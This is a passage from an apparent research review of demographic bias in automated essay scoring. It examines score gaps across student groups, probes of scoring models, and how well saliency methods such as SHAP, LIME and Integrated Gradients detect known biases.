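Two raters scored each PERSUADE essay. If we treat their agreement of 0.745 as the reliability of one rating, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 2 × 0.745 / 1.745 = 0.854. The table shows the differences in average human score multiplied by 1 − 0.854 = 0.146.

| Comparison | Difference in average human score (points) | Gap expected from rating error (points) | Matched gap measured (standard deviations) |
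|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Black and White students | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Hispanic and White students | −0.34 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Asian and White students | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Low-income students and others | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| English learners and others | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Students with disabilities and others | −0.61 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

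The last two columns are comparable if the standard deviation of the scores is about one point. In that case, rating error alone could explain most of the gaps for income, English learning and disability. The two statistically significant gaps are about 0.03 larger than expected, and the gap for Asian students has the opposite sign. This calculation is rough because the final scores may not be simple averages of two ratings.

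It also doesn't show that the model is unbiased. Raters who share a prejudice agree with each other, which makes their scores look more reliable. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that the human scores may be biased, in which case the model could be fairer than the raters. To check this, they would need other test questions known to be unbiased, and they found no public dataset that has them.

Matched gaps can also arise because the model and the raters weight features of the writing differently. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* (2026) compared how the language model Qwen and human raters weighted 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. Qwen gave more weight to grammar, vocabulary and complex sentences, while the raters tolerated minor errors and gave more weight to content and presentation. Suppose two groups both average a 3 from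 the raters, but one has better ideas and weaker grammar. Qwen would probably score that group lower, even if it applied the same rule to everyone. Saliency could show how much of the gap comes from grammar.

### Where the direction changes

Studies of PERSUADE agree that gender matters relatively little. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, compared nine scoring methods on 20,626 of its essays and found bias most often for economic status and least often for gender. They used three measures, which ask how much a writer's group explains of:

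- the squared error of the model's score;
- the signed error, meaning the model's score minus the human score;
- the signed error after adjusting for the human score, which is closest to a matched gap.

The results for economic status depended heavily on the method. SkipFlow, whose saliency fell mostly on the opening of an essay in the 2020 study described earlier, did worst, with an average absolute error 0.31 points larger for disadvantaged students. The first two measures flagged it on 10 of 12 questions. For a scorer built on three layers of BERT, the difference in error was only 0.005 points, and only the third measure flagged it, on 3 questions. Three of the four methods trained on other questions made smaller errors for disadvantaged students on average. Absolute error doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low, so these averages don't show which group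 got higher scores than it should have.

For Asian American students, the direction of the gap varies by model. XLNet scored them slightly higher than matched White students, though the difference was not significant. A FutureEd article describes an ETS study in which GPT-4o scored them lower than human raters did, while some of ETS's older scoring systems had scored them higher. One suggested reason is that GPT-4o rarely gave a 6, the top score, while the raters gave 6s to many Asian American students.

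Comparing only essays with the same human score would remove a gap caused by a model giving too few 6s. Suppose a model gives a 5 to every essay with a human score of 6 and matches the human score on all others. If 10 percent of one group's essays and 4 percent of another's have a human score of 6, the first group loses 0.06 points more on average. But essays with the same human score always get the same model score, so the matched gap is zero. The researchers also gave GPT-4o no graded examples, though such examples might have led it to give 6s more often.

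Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared how prompted models and a traditional system score essays by English learners. They used 541 essays by third and fourth graders in one American school district. The traditional system, PEG, combines more than 800 linguistic features with deep learning and was trained on earlier student essays. The prompted models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) received the rubric, five graded examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Every system's scores agreed less with the human rater's on essays by English learners than on essays by other students.

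| Scoring system | QWK, English learners | QWK, others |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Which system looks fairer depends on whether the measure adjusts for the human score. Without the adjustment, errors on the total score differed significantly between English learners and others for PEG but not for the three language models. With the adjustment, the difference was significant for all three language models but not for PEG. The effects were small, and group membership explained at most 1.6 percent of the variance in a language model's total-score errors.

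PEG's pattern resembles that of the noisy simulated scorer described earlier, whose gaps almost disappeared once the groups had the same mix of human scores. The same explanation fits PEG if it gave English learners higher scores than the raters did, but the results leave this unclear. The unadjusted difference was +0.69 for PEG, on a scale from 6 to 30, and between −0.21 and −0.35 for the language models. Huang and Wilson describe this measure as detecting scores that are too high or too low, but define it by the absolute size of the error. If they used signed errors, PEG favored English learners relative to other students and the language models disadvantaged them. If they used absolute errors, PEG was less accurate for English learners than for other students, and the language models were more accurate.

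Newer models have since overtaken all the models in these studies, and their gaps may differ in both size and direction.

### First language and TOEFL essays

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested Google's Gemma-3-27B on all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays, 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. The model had been fine-tuned on 480 other TOEFL essays and gave scores from 0 to 5 in half points. The public collection gives the human scores only as bands, which are low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). Gemma's score fell in the same band as the raters' for 77.8 percent of the essays.

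Within every band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher scores on average than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The difference was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. The model placed 48.3 percent of the European group's low-band essays in the low band, compared with 66.0 percent of the East Asian group's. It placed nearly all the others in the medium band.

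Gemma was more accurate for East Asian-language writers in the low band because it was less likely to score them too high. The same tendency toward lower scores hurt them in the high band, where the model recognized 85.6 percent of German speakers' essays as high but only 51.6 percent of Japanese speakers'. An auditor who compared only accuracy would find opposite biases in the two bands, even though the scores shifted in the same direction.

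The training data doesn't seem to explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of the training essays, 56 and 52, but the model scored Korean speakers 0.34 standard deviations below the average for their band and Spanish speakers 0.11 above it.

Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may react to features of a first language that the rubric doesn't cover, or essays by speakers of European languages may really be better than essays in the same band by speakers of East Asian languages. Gayed's figures give some support to the second. Across the 11 languages, the average offset within bands correlates at 0.94 with the share of essays that the human raters placed in the high band. German speakers had the largest share, 61 percent, and the highest offset. Japanese speakers had the smallest share, 17 percent, and tied with Korean speakers for the lowest offset.

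A group with many high-band essays probably also has many essays near the top of the medium band. Suppose 20 percent of one group's medium-band essays deserve a 2.5, 30 percent a 3 and 50 percent a 3.5, while the shares in another group are 40, 35 and 25 percent. A perfectly accurate model would give the first group an average score of 3.15 and the second about 2.93. That 0.22-point gap is two-thirds of the gap Gayed found in the medium band.

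The correlation can't rule out bias, because a model that unfairly rewarded a style common among German speakers could produce the same correlation, especially if the human raters also liked that style. Exceptions may be more informative, such as French and Hindi speakers, who had almost the same offset (+0.32 and +0.29) although the raters placed 42 percent of French speakers' essays in the high band and 58 percent of Hindi speakers'. The original half-point scores, which the public collection leaves out, would allow a much better comparison.

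Gayed also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gave the most lenient scores to German speakers among four language groups. This suggests the effect isn't limited to Gemma, although both studies used TOEFL11, so differences in essay quality within the score bands could have produced both results.

### Reading group membership from a scoring model

Kwako and Ormerod tested whether a trained XLNet scorer encodes a writer's group, which a score gap alone doesn't show. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict group membership from the model's hidden state h. They froze the scorer except for its final layer, which turns h into a score, and replaced that layer with one that predicts gender, race or another characteristic from h. If the new layer succeeds, the scoring model encodes that characteristic.

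They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guesses no better than chance and 1 for perfect guesses. Almost all values were below 0.4, and those for gender were typically around 0.2. Four simple measures of an essay, such as its word count and readability, predicted gender with a kappa of 0.11, so the hidden state contained a little more information about gender than these measures did.

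The exception was English-learner status on a question about distance learning, where kappa was 0.75. A separate XLNet model trained only to recognize English learners reached 0.77 on the same essays. The scoring model had therefore kept nearly all the information about English-learner status that XLNet could extract from the text, although it was trained only to predict scores.

This question may stand out because it had more English learners. In the part of PERSUADE that a later study used, 25 percent of the writers on distance learning were non-native speakers, compared with 3 to 7 percent on five other questions. With so few English learners on those five questions, a probe may learn to predict "not an English learner" for every writer. Those predictions would be correct for at least 93 percent of the writers but have a kappa of 0.

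The size of the score gap didn't track how well the probe performed. The matched gap for English learners was −0.28 standard deviations on distance learning and −0.33 on a question about a supposed face on Mars, where the probe's kappa was 0.00, no better than chance.

Score differences can also help a probe identify English learners. A scoring model's hidden state must contain information about the score, and English learners get lower scores on average, so a probe could do better than chance just by labeling low-scoring essays as written by English learners. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that they didn't control for this. Training and testing the probe on essays with the same score would remove the effect.

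### Encoded and used

Kwako and Ormerod say that they can't tell whether the scoring model used the group information in its hidden state. A toy model shows why a probe can't answer this question. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers. The first, q, is the quality of the essay, and the second, g, is 1 if the essay has signs of a second language and 0 if it doesn't. Two scorers share this hidden state:

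scorer 1: score = q

scorer 2: score = q − 0.3g

If all second-language writers' essays have these signs and no other essays do, a probe that reads g identifies the writer's group perfectly in both scorers. Changing g from 0 to 1 leaves the first scorer's score the same but lowers the second's by 0.3 points. Both scorers encode group membership but only the second uses it, and the probe can't distinguish them.

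Real hidden states work similarly, but contain hundreds of numbers. A regression head computes w · h + b, so two essays with the same value of w · h get the same score, however much their hidden states differ in other ways. A probe can use a different weighted sum of the same numbers, including one that doesn't affect the score.

Comparing the probe's weights with the head's is not enough to show that the model doesn't use group information, because an earlier layer may already have used it. Suppose that layer detects a second-language writer and subtracts 0.3 from q. The final layer of scorer 1 doesn't use g, but the writer still loses 0.3 points. To find such an effect, researchers have to change the group information inside the model and check whether the score changes.

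A probe can also fail to identify a group that a model treats unfairly, because the model doesn't need to identify the group's members to penalize something they do more often. In the earlier example, 40 percent of second-language writers and 10 percent of native speakers misspell a word, and the model deducts 0.30 points for it. If second-language writers are a tenth of the test takers, they write only 31 percent of the essays with a misspelling. A probe whose only input is whether an essay has a misspelling would be most accurate if it always predicted "native speaker", so its kappa would be 0.

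### When GPT-4o guesses who wrote an essay

Users of a prompted model can ask it directly about the writer. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess the gender and language background of the writers of 5,592 PERSUADE essays. The model could also answer "uncertain", and it scored the same essays in separate sessions.

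GPT-4o predicted the writer's gender for only 8 percent of the essays, and 92 percent of those predictions were correct. It predicted language background for almost all of the essays, with an average accuracy of 82 percent. Answering "native" every time would have been more accurate, because about 90 percent of the writers were native speakers. The distance-learning essays provide the clearest evidence that GPT-4o can recognize language background. It was right for 86 percent of them, while always answering "native" would have been right for 75 percent. Kwako and Ormerod's most successful probe also predicted language background.

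When GPT-4o had guessed a writer's language background correctly, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had guessed wrongly or was uncertain, the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a link between recognizing a writer's background and biased scoring.

The same pattern could appear if the scores depended only on the text. Suppose GPT-4o's average error is 0.8 points on essays that look second-language and 0.5 on all others, whoever wrote them. Among correct guesses, only the non-native speakers' essays look second-language, so the error is 0.3 points larger for non-native speakers. Among wrong guesses, only the native speakers' essays look second-language, so the error is 0.3 points smaller for non-native speakers. The gap also reversed in the distance-learning essays,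 where the error was 0.17 points larger for non-native speakers when GPT-4o had guessed correctly and 0.25 points smaller when it hadn't.

Larger errors also don't have to mean lower scores. In a regression on all the essays, the fitted error was about 0.42 points higher for correctly identified non-native speakers than for correctly identified native speakers. Some fitted errors for individual questions are negative, so the errors can't be absolute values. If they are the model's score minus the human score, as in the group's 2024 study, GPT-4o scored the non-native speakers it recognized more generously. That would be the opposite of the gap Kwako and Ormerod found for English learners with XLNet.

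## Tests of whether saliency detects a known bias

In controlled tests, researchers build a bias into a model, or measure its bias by a method other than saliency, and then check whether the saliency values reflect it. Studies of real scoring models can't settle whether saliency reveals bias, because nobody knows exactly how biased those models are.

None of the tests described here used a scoring model. Most come from hate speech detection, tables of personal data or images, where the sensitive feature is often a visible word or column. A penalty for a dialect in an essay is harder to find.

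Many audits that use saliency have no known bias to check against. In *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to measure how strongly five open-weight models linked hostile descriptions to groups such as Jews, Muslims and immigrants. Jews were among the three groups with the highest bias scores in four of the models. To check the method, they confirmed that one model linked the word "Holocaust" most strongly to Jews. This shows that the method can detect a real association, but they had no separate measure of each model's hostility, so a wrong bias score could go unnoticed.

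### Group words in hate speech detection

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They used five language models to judge whether online comments were toxic. They fine-tuned two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled comments, and prompted Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B with a yes-or-no question. Every comment mentioned a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They removed comments with slurs, because a slur is legitimate evidence that a comment is toxic.

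To measure the bias in a single prediction, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and ran the model again:

individual unfairness = | P(original comment) − average P(versions about the other groups) |

P is the probability of the label the model chose for the original comment. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic. The same comment gets 0.66 when it is about Christians and 0.74 when it is about Jews. Those two average 0.70, so the individual unfairness is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. For BERT, the average individual unfairness over all comments was 3.2 percentage points for race, 0.7 for gender and 1.3 for religion.

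With three groups, this measure can miss a bias. If the original text got a probability of 0.80 and the other two versions got 0.90 and 0.70, their average would be 0.80 and the measured unfairness would be 0, even though each swap changed the probability by 0.10. The measure doesn't have this problem for race and gender, which each had only two groups.

Wang and colleagues then computed saliency in 16 ways. For each comment, they recorded the saliency value of the group word with the largest effect, positive or negative. If saliency detects bias, this value should be large for the comments where swapping the group changes the prediction most. They calculated the correlation between these values and the changes in prediction separately for each group and each predicted label, then averaged the absolute correlations.

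They left out models that reason before answering, because those models' predictions depended mostly on the written reasoning rather than on the comment. Their results therefore don't cover scoring models of this kind.

### How well saliency tracked the bias

The table shows the correlations for race on Civil Comments, one of the two comment collections. "Unsigned" means the length of the vector of values for a word's embedding, which is never negative. "Signed" means the average of those values. This average is the word's usual signed share divided by a constant, so using it doesn't change the correlations.

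| Method | BERT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Gradient, unsigned | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and the unsigned gradient methods are effective for finding biased predictions, and they got similar results for other models and for the second collection, Jigsaw. But the correlations are moderate. Even the strongest ones in the table mean that saliency accounts for only about 38 percent of the variation in BERT's bias (0.62² ≈ 0.38) and 10 percent in Qwen3's.

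Kernel SHAP and signed Integrated Gradients have the worst results. They are the methods that satisfy completeness, which an auditor would need to divide a score gap among features. On Qwen3, both were nearly useless for finding biased predictions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that signed methods do worse because they have to get the direction of a word's effect right. The test may also put signed methods at a disadvantage because individual unfairness ignores direction, so saliencies of +0.1 and −0.1 could both go with a change of 0.1. This is probably not the main reason, because when Wang and colleagues removed the signs from the occlusion values, the correlation only rose from 0.62 to 0.66 for BERT and fell slightly for Qwen3.

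Occlusion's success is weaker evidence for saliency than it seems, because occlusion deletes the group word, and Wang and colleagues measured bias by swapping that word, which is a similar change. We would expect the two methods to agree even if saliency revealed nothing more than a swap does.

Faithfulness tests didn't identify the best methods for detecting bias. For BERT, signed Integrated Gradients did much better than the unsigned version on comprehensiveness (10.7 against 4.8) but was worse at detecting bias. Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests cover all the words in a text, whereas their own test covers only the group words. A test maker who chose a method for its faithfulness results could therefore choose one that is poor at finding bias.

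Saliency identified biased predictions better than asking a language model whether they were biased. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B whether stereotypes had influenced its own answers, it flagged only 86 of 4,000 predictions. Those were less biased than the rest, with an average individual unfairness of 0.07 percentage points against 2.59. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399 of the predictions, which averaged 4.42 points against 2.35 for the rest. Flagging the half of the comments whose group words had the largest unsigned gradients gave an average of 5.02 points for the flagged half and 0.09 for the other half.

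Part of that last contrast may come from how certain the model was. Suppose naming a particular group always adds the same amount of evidence for "toxic", enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.62. The same evidence would raise a probability of 0.99 only to 0.994. If the gradients measure changes in probability, they also shrink when the model is nearly certain, so they would rise and fall with individual unfairness even if the model's underlying bias were the same for every comment. A regression head doesn't flatten out near the ends of a scale, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned scoring models.

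### Choosing the fairer model

A test maker with several candidate models might pick the one with the least saliency on sensitive words. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on seven versions of each encoder and four versions of each prompted model, most of which they modified to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average absolute saliency on group words in 200 or 500 comments, then compared this ranking with each version's average individual unfairness on separate test comments.

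Some saliency methods gave good rankings for some kinds of bias, but none did so consistently. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the same 200 or 500 comments worked better and often took less computation. For the prompted models, direct measurement ranked all four versions perfectly. Wang and colleagues advise against using saliency to choose between models.

The result seems to contradict the success within a single model. Wang and colleagues think this is because methods for reducing bias also change the saliency values, so values from different models aren't comparable. Suppose swapping the group changes two predictions by 2 and 6 points in both model 1 and model 2. The group words have saliencies of 0.01 and 0.03 in model 1, and 0.10 and 0.30 in model 2. Within each model, the prediction with the larger saliency is the more biased one. But the average saliencies are 0.02 and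 0.20, so model 2 looks ten times as biased as model 1, even though they are equally biased.

They also tested whether the difference between groups in average saliency on group words predicted the differences in accuracy and error rates, which is closer to the comparison people want to make for scoring models. The saliency difference predicted them no better than chance.

Differences in error rates on the first set of comments also failed to predict the differences on the test comments, so this failure isn't specific to saliency. Small samples are a likely reason. If each group has 80 toxic comments and a model misses 40 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends about 15 points in either direction, while the actual difference for BERT on race was 10 points. Still, the result doesn't support using a saliency difference between groups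 as a substitute for a measured gap in outcomes.

### Training a model to rely less on sensitive words

Saliency can also be part of a model's training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction error + α × saliency on group words

They tried several values of α, which sets the strength of the penalty, and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and measured fairness on held-out comments.

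This approach substantially reduced the difference between groups in false negatives (toxic comments the model missed) for race, gender and religion. It also reduced individual unfairness for race, and most versions lost little or no accuracy. Combining it with established ways of reducing bias worked better than either approach alone.

The established methods often improved one measure and worsened another. One of them adds copies of the training comments with the groups swapped. For BERT, this made the output depend less on which racial group a comment mentioned, cutting individual unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but the difference in false negative rates between racial groups rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

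Dimanov and colleagues had earlier found that reducing saliency on sensitive features could harm both accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to choosing α by measured fairness, whereas Dimanov and colleagues had chosen it by accuracy. So Wang and colleagues' method depended on a measure of bias that doesn't come from saliency.

The developer of a scoring model would also have to decide which words the penalty should cover. Covering misspelled words would make sense for a score on ideas, but not for a score on spelling and grammar.

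Training a model to put less saliency on race words could make it look fairer than it is, since this directly lowers the values that an auditor would examine. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating their detection test on BERT models trained this way. Occlusion and most of the unsigned gradient methods still found the biased predictions. Attention weights became much less useful, especially when training had penalized attention, and Integrated Gradients became less useful when training had penalized gradients. An auditor should therefore avoid the kind of method the developer used in training. People can also deliberately build models whose explanations hide a bias.

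### Income predictions with a column for sex

In tables of personal data, the sensitive feature usually has its own column. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They used US census data from 1994 and newer data from California and Louisiana, with sex and race among the inputs.

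They compared how often the model predicted a high income for men and for women. They also used LIME and SHAP to compare the average saliency of the sex column between men and women with a high predicted income. Finally, they used DiCE, which looks for a small change to a person's data that would reverse the prediction, rather than computing saliency. They counted how much more often that change included the person's sex for women than for men.

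| Data | Difference in high-income predictions | LIME difference | SHAP difference | DiCE difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1994 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 |
| California, 2023 | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 |

All the methods showed that sex worked against women, in line with the predictions, but they ranked the three datasets differently by the size of the effect. LIME gave the same order as the predictions, with Louisiana first and California last. SHAP swapped California and the 1994 data, and DiCE put the 1994 data first. A random order of three would be right one time in six, so LIME's match is weak evidence that it is better than the others.

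Papanikou and colleagues then removed the sex column and retrained the models. The difference in predictions fell from 0.256 to 0.129 in Louisiana and from 0.108 to 0.064 in California, but only from 0.165 to 0.152 in the 1994 data. In the 1994 data, SHAP showed that marital status and family relationship, which are both correlated with sex, had become more important.

This second experiment is closer to scoring, because scoring models usually have no column for the writer's group either. SHAP did show that the effect had moved to marital status, but to recognize the bias, a reader had to know already that marital status can stand in for sex. An auditor of essay scores would likewise have to know that "temperatur" is a German spelling.

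They also found that averaging absolute values can hide a bias completely. In the 1994 data, the average absolute LIME value for sex was nearly the same for men and women, but the signed values showed that sex raised men's predictions and lowered women's. For example, if the averages were +0.07 for men and −0.07 for women, the difference would be 0.14 with the signs and 0 without them.

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result that unsigned values work better, because the two tests require different information. Unsigned values can show which predictions depend on a group word, but signs are needed to tell whom the dependence hurts. A study of scores needs both, so it could sensibly use an unsigned method to find suspicious responses and then change those responses to see which way the score moves.

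### Bias when the text doesn't name the group

A model can also react to words that act as proxies for a group. Haque, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations*, call this indirect bias. In their example, a hate speech detector trained not to react to the word "Muslim" still labels a harmless comment as hateful because of the word "quran". They argue that such words vary from case to case, so nobody can list them all in advance.

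Their solution is to train a second model to predict the group from the same text. If both models give most of their attention to the same words, the first may be relying on information about the group. For each text, they take the k percent of words with the most attention in each model and calculate

overlap = words in both sets / words in either set

In the 47-word essay B, the top 20 percent is about nine words. If the two models share five of their top nine words, the overlap is 5/13, or 0.38. Haque and colleagues repeat this for many values of k and use the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 if the two models always pick the same words.

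One of their three datasets resembles scoring because the group is a trait of the writer that most of the texts don't mention. It contains 33,600 Amazon book reviews, grouped by the reviewer's gender, which they inferred from the reviewer's name. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and women's reviews were positive about 20 percentage points more often than men's.

| Model for book reviews | Accuracy | Difference in positive predictions | Attention overlap |
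|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.921 | 0.187 | 0.724 |
| Training to equalize predictions | 0.748 | 0.080 | 0.713 |
| The same, plus a penalty on similar attention | 0.725 | 0.081 | 0.512 |

The second row uses adversarial training, which makes it hard for another network to guess the group from the model's predictions. This more than halved the difference in predictions between men and women but hardly changed the attention overlap. The penalty on similar attention then lowered the overlap a lot but left the difference in predictions unchanged. On a hate speech dataset, changing the mix of training examples cut the gap in detection rates from 0.181 to 0.016, while the overlap stayed near 0.71.

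Haque and colleagues conclude that a model can have fair outcomes and still make decisions in a biased way. But their results would be the same if attention overlap had little to do with bias.

There are good reasons to expect a high overlap in an unbiased model. Two models that choose words at random have an expected overlap of roughly k/(2 − k), where k is the proportion of words chosen. The area under that curve is 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.39. Haque and colleagues count a curve below the diagonal, which has an area of 0.5 under it, as a sign of no indirect bias. But real models don't choose at random, and two models built from the same pretrained network may give weight to the same names or punctuation whatever their task. A useful control would be a model trained to predict something irrelevant, such as the day of the week the review appeared. If its overlap with the review classifier were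 also 0.7, the figure for gender would be very weak evidence of bias.

Some overlap is also legitimate. If women write more positive reviews, a word like "loved" helps to predict both the rating and the reviewer's gender. Grammar errors on a language test help to predict both a lower score and a second-language writer, so even a fair scoring model for that test would share many important words with a model that recognizes second-language writers.

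Since the method relies on attention weights, it also doesn't show how much the shared words changed the prediction. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has marked which words in these datasets are sensitive, so their experiments can test whether the overlap goes down, but not whether the method finds the right words.

### Cues that nobody suspected

Auditors often don't know which bias to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted artificial cues in images and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They tested whether saliency and two other kinds of explanation would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods also sometimes pointed to a cue that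 the model didn't use.

Researchers now also plant cues in text. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as cues that had a known effect on whether a model called the review positive or negative. They found attention heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. This helps explain how a model uses a cue, but the researchers knew from the start that the cue was a name.

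An explanation is easiest to check when the cue has a definite location. *Towards Fairness for the Right Reasons* (2025), a study of image models, describes an established measure that divides the saliency inside a box by the saliency outside it. If the box surrounds a planted cue and contains 60 percent of the saliency, the ratio is 1.5. This measure can't be used for cues that don't fit in a box, such as a blurred background or the length of an essay.

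One possible way to search without a list is to adapt a method from De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens, who train a classifier to predict a property of a whole image from one small patch. The patches where it succeeds must contain information about that property. For essays, one could train a model to predict the writer's first language from a single sentence. This would locate sentences with signs of a second language, but it wouldn't show whether the scoring model uses those signs.

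### Whether people can see the bias

Even if saliency maps contain evidence of bias, people looking at them may miss it. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do explanations expose bias?* with 40 people and three face recognition models. One model counted as fair because its training images were balanced. The training images for the other two showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. Each person compared saliency maps from pairs of models in 32 trials.

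When one of the two models had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front, people preferred the fair model in 52.8 percent of trials, no better than guessing. When the biased model had instead seen light-skinned faces only from the front, people chose it in 58.1 percent of trials. Their confidence didn't consistently depend on which model was fair.

The second result has a p-value of 0.005, but the test assumes that all trials are independent. Each person made many choices, so a few people with a strong preference for one style of map could have produced much of the effect. It is safer to conclude that the maps didn't help.

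Face recognition is also a hard case for detecting bias with saliency maps, because the bias concerned the angles from which the model had seen some faces, and a single map doesn't show what was missing from the training images. Wang and colleagues report that saliency signals did help people audit hate speech detectors. In that task, a reader can easily see that a detector relied on the word "Muslim" and knows that it shouldn't have.

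A teacher looking at a saliency map of an essay is probably somewhere in between. A large negative value on "temperatur" in a science answer is easy to notice and object to. Small negative values on verb endings throughout an essay would look like noise, and nobody could tell from one essay whether other writers lose as much for the same endings.

### From group words to features of writing

Some student writing does name a group, with phrases such as "our mosque" or "my two mums", and a test maker can apply Wang and colleagues' procedure to these phrases directly. If an essay gets 3.1 with "our mosque" and 3.3 with "our church", it is hard to see how a rubric could justify the 0.2-point difference. Saliency adds little here, because anyone who can list the words in advance can also swap them and score the essay again.

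Saliency would be more useful for features that are harder to list or swap than group words, such as dialect, sentence structure and length. But the tests with group words provide the least support for using it on these features.

Saliency may miss a bias if its effect is spread over many words. Suppose a scoring model deducts 0.3 points from an essay for its dialect, and each saliency value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the whole deduction fell on one word, its value of −0.3 would stand out, but spread evenly over 60 words the deduction would be only −0.005 per word, a quarter of that standard deviation. Recording only the largest value, as Wang and colleagues did for group words, would miss almost the entire deduction.

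Adding up the 60 values recovers the −0.3 deduction, but it also adds up their errors. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √60, or about 0.15, so the deduction is only about twice as large as the error. An auditor could reduce the error by averaging over many essays, as long as the errors are random and not larger or more one-sided for some groups. The auditor would also need to know which 60 words to add up.

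Some features of a dialect or a second language leave no word to highlight. Speakers of languages without articles often omit "the" in English, and any saliency for that error must fall on the neighbouring words. A map might show a negative value for "street" in "trees cool street", and a reader could not tell that the missing article caused it.

A bias toward longer essays can also be hard to see in saliency values. If a model adds 0.002 points for every word, a 300-word essay gets 0.2 points more than a 200-word essay for length alone, but no word has a saliency above 0.002. If the baseline is padding of the same length as the essay, the effect can disappear from the saliency values entirely, because the model may give the baseline the same points for length.

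Test makers could measure how serious these problems are by planting a bias in a scoring model. For example, they could take essays with human scores, deduct 0.3 points from every essay that omits an article, and train a model on the altered scores. They would train a second model on the original scores as a control. An auditor who didn't know which feature they had chosen would examine the saliency values from both models. Repeating this with a single word, a sentence pattern and length would show which kinds of bias saliency can find and how large they have to be. The control model would show how often the auditor reports a bias that nobody planted.

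## Errors of the saliency methods that vary by word and by group

A saliency method can overstate or understate what a word did to the score. If the error is larger for one group's words, the group averages will differ even when the scoring model treats both groups alike. For any feature, such as misspelling,

reported saliency = effect on the score + error of the method

and therefore

group difference in reported saliency = difference in effect + difference in average error

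An error of the same size in both groups cancels out when the groups are compared. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved the same relation for whole predictions in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. When a simple model imitates a complex one, the gap between groups in the simple model's output differs from the complex model's gap by exactly the difference between the simple model's average errors for the two groups.

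Completeness doesn't prevent these errors, because it fixes only the total of the word attributions for each response. A method that deducts 0.05 points too many for the misspelled words still satisfies completeness if it adds 0.05 points too many for other words.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

Kamp and colleagues looked for such errors by explaining models that had nothing to learn, because the labels in their training data were random. They generated sequences of 20 tokens for three datasets. One contained only full stops and commas, another mixed full stops with the words "table" and "the", and a third put a set of different punctuation marks in random order. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, ten times each on 8,000 sequences. As expected, the models classified new sequences no better than chance.

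For each of 1,000 test sequences, they recorded which token had the highest saliency. An unbiased method should select every position and every kind of token equally often. They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence introduced earlier and runs from 0 to 1. A method that chose the first of 20 tokens half the time, and otherwise chose evenly among the other 19, would have a distance of about 0.45.

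The table shows the results for the third dataset. It lists gradients and Integrated Gradients with and without a multiplication by the input.

| Method | Position, BERT | Kind of token, BERT | Kind of token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
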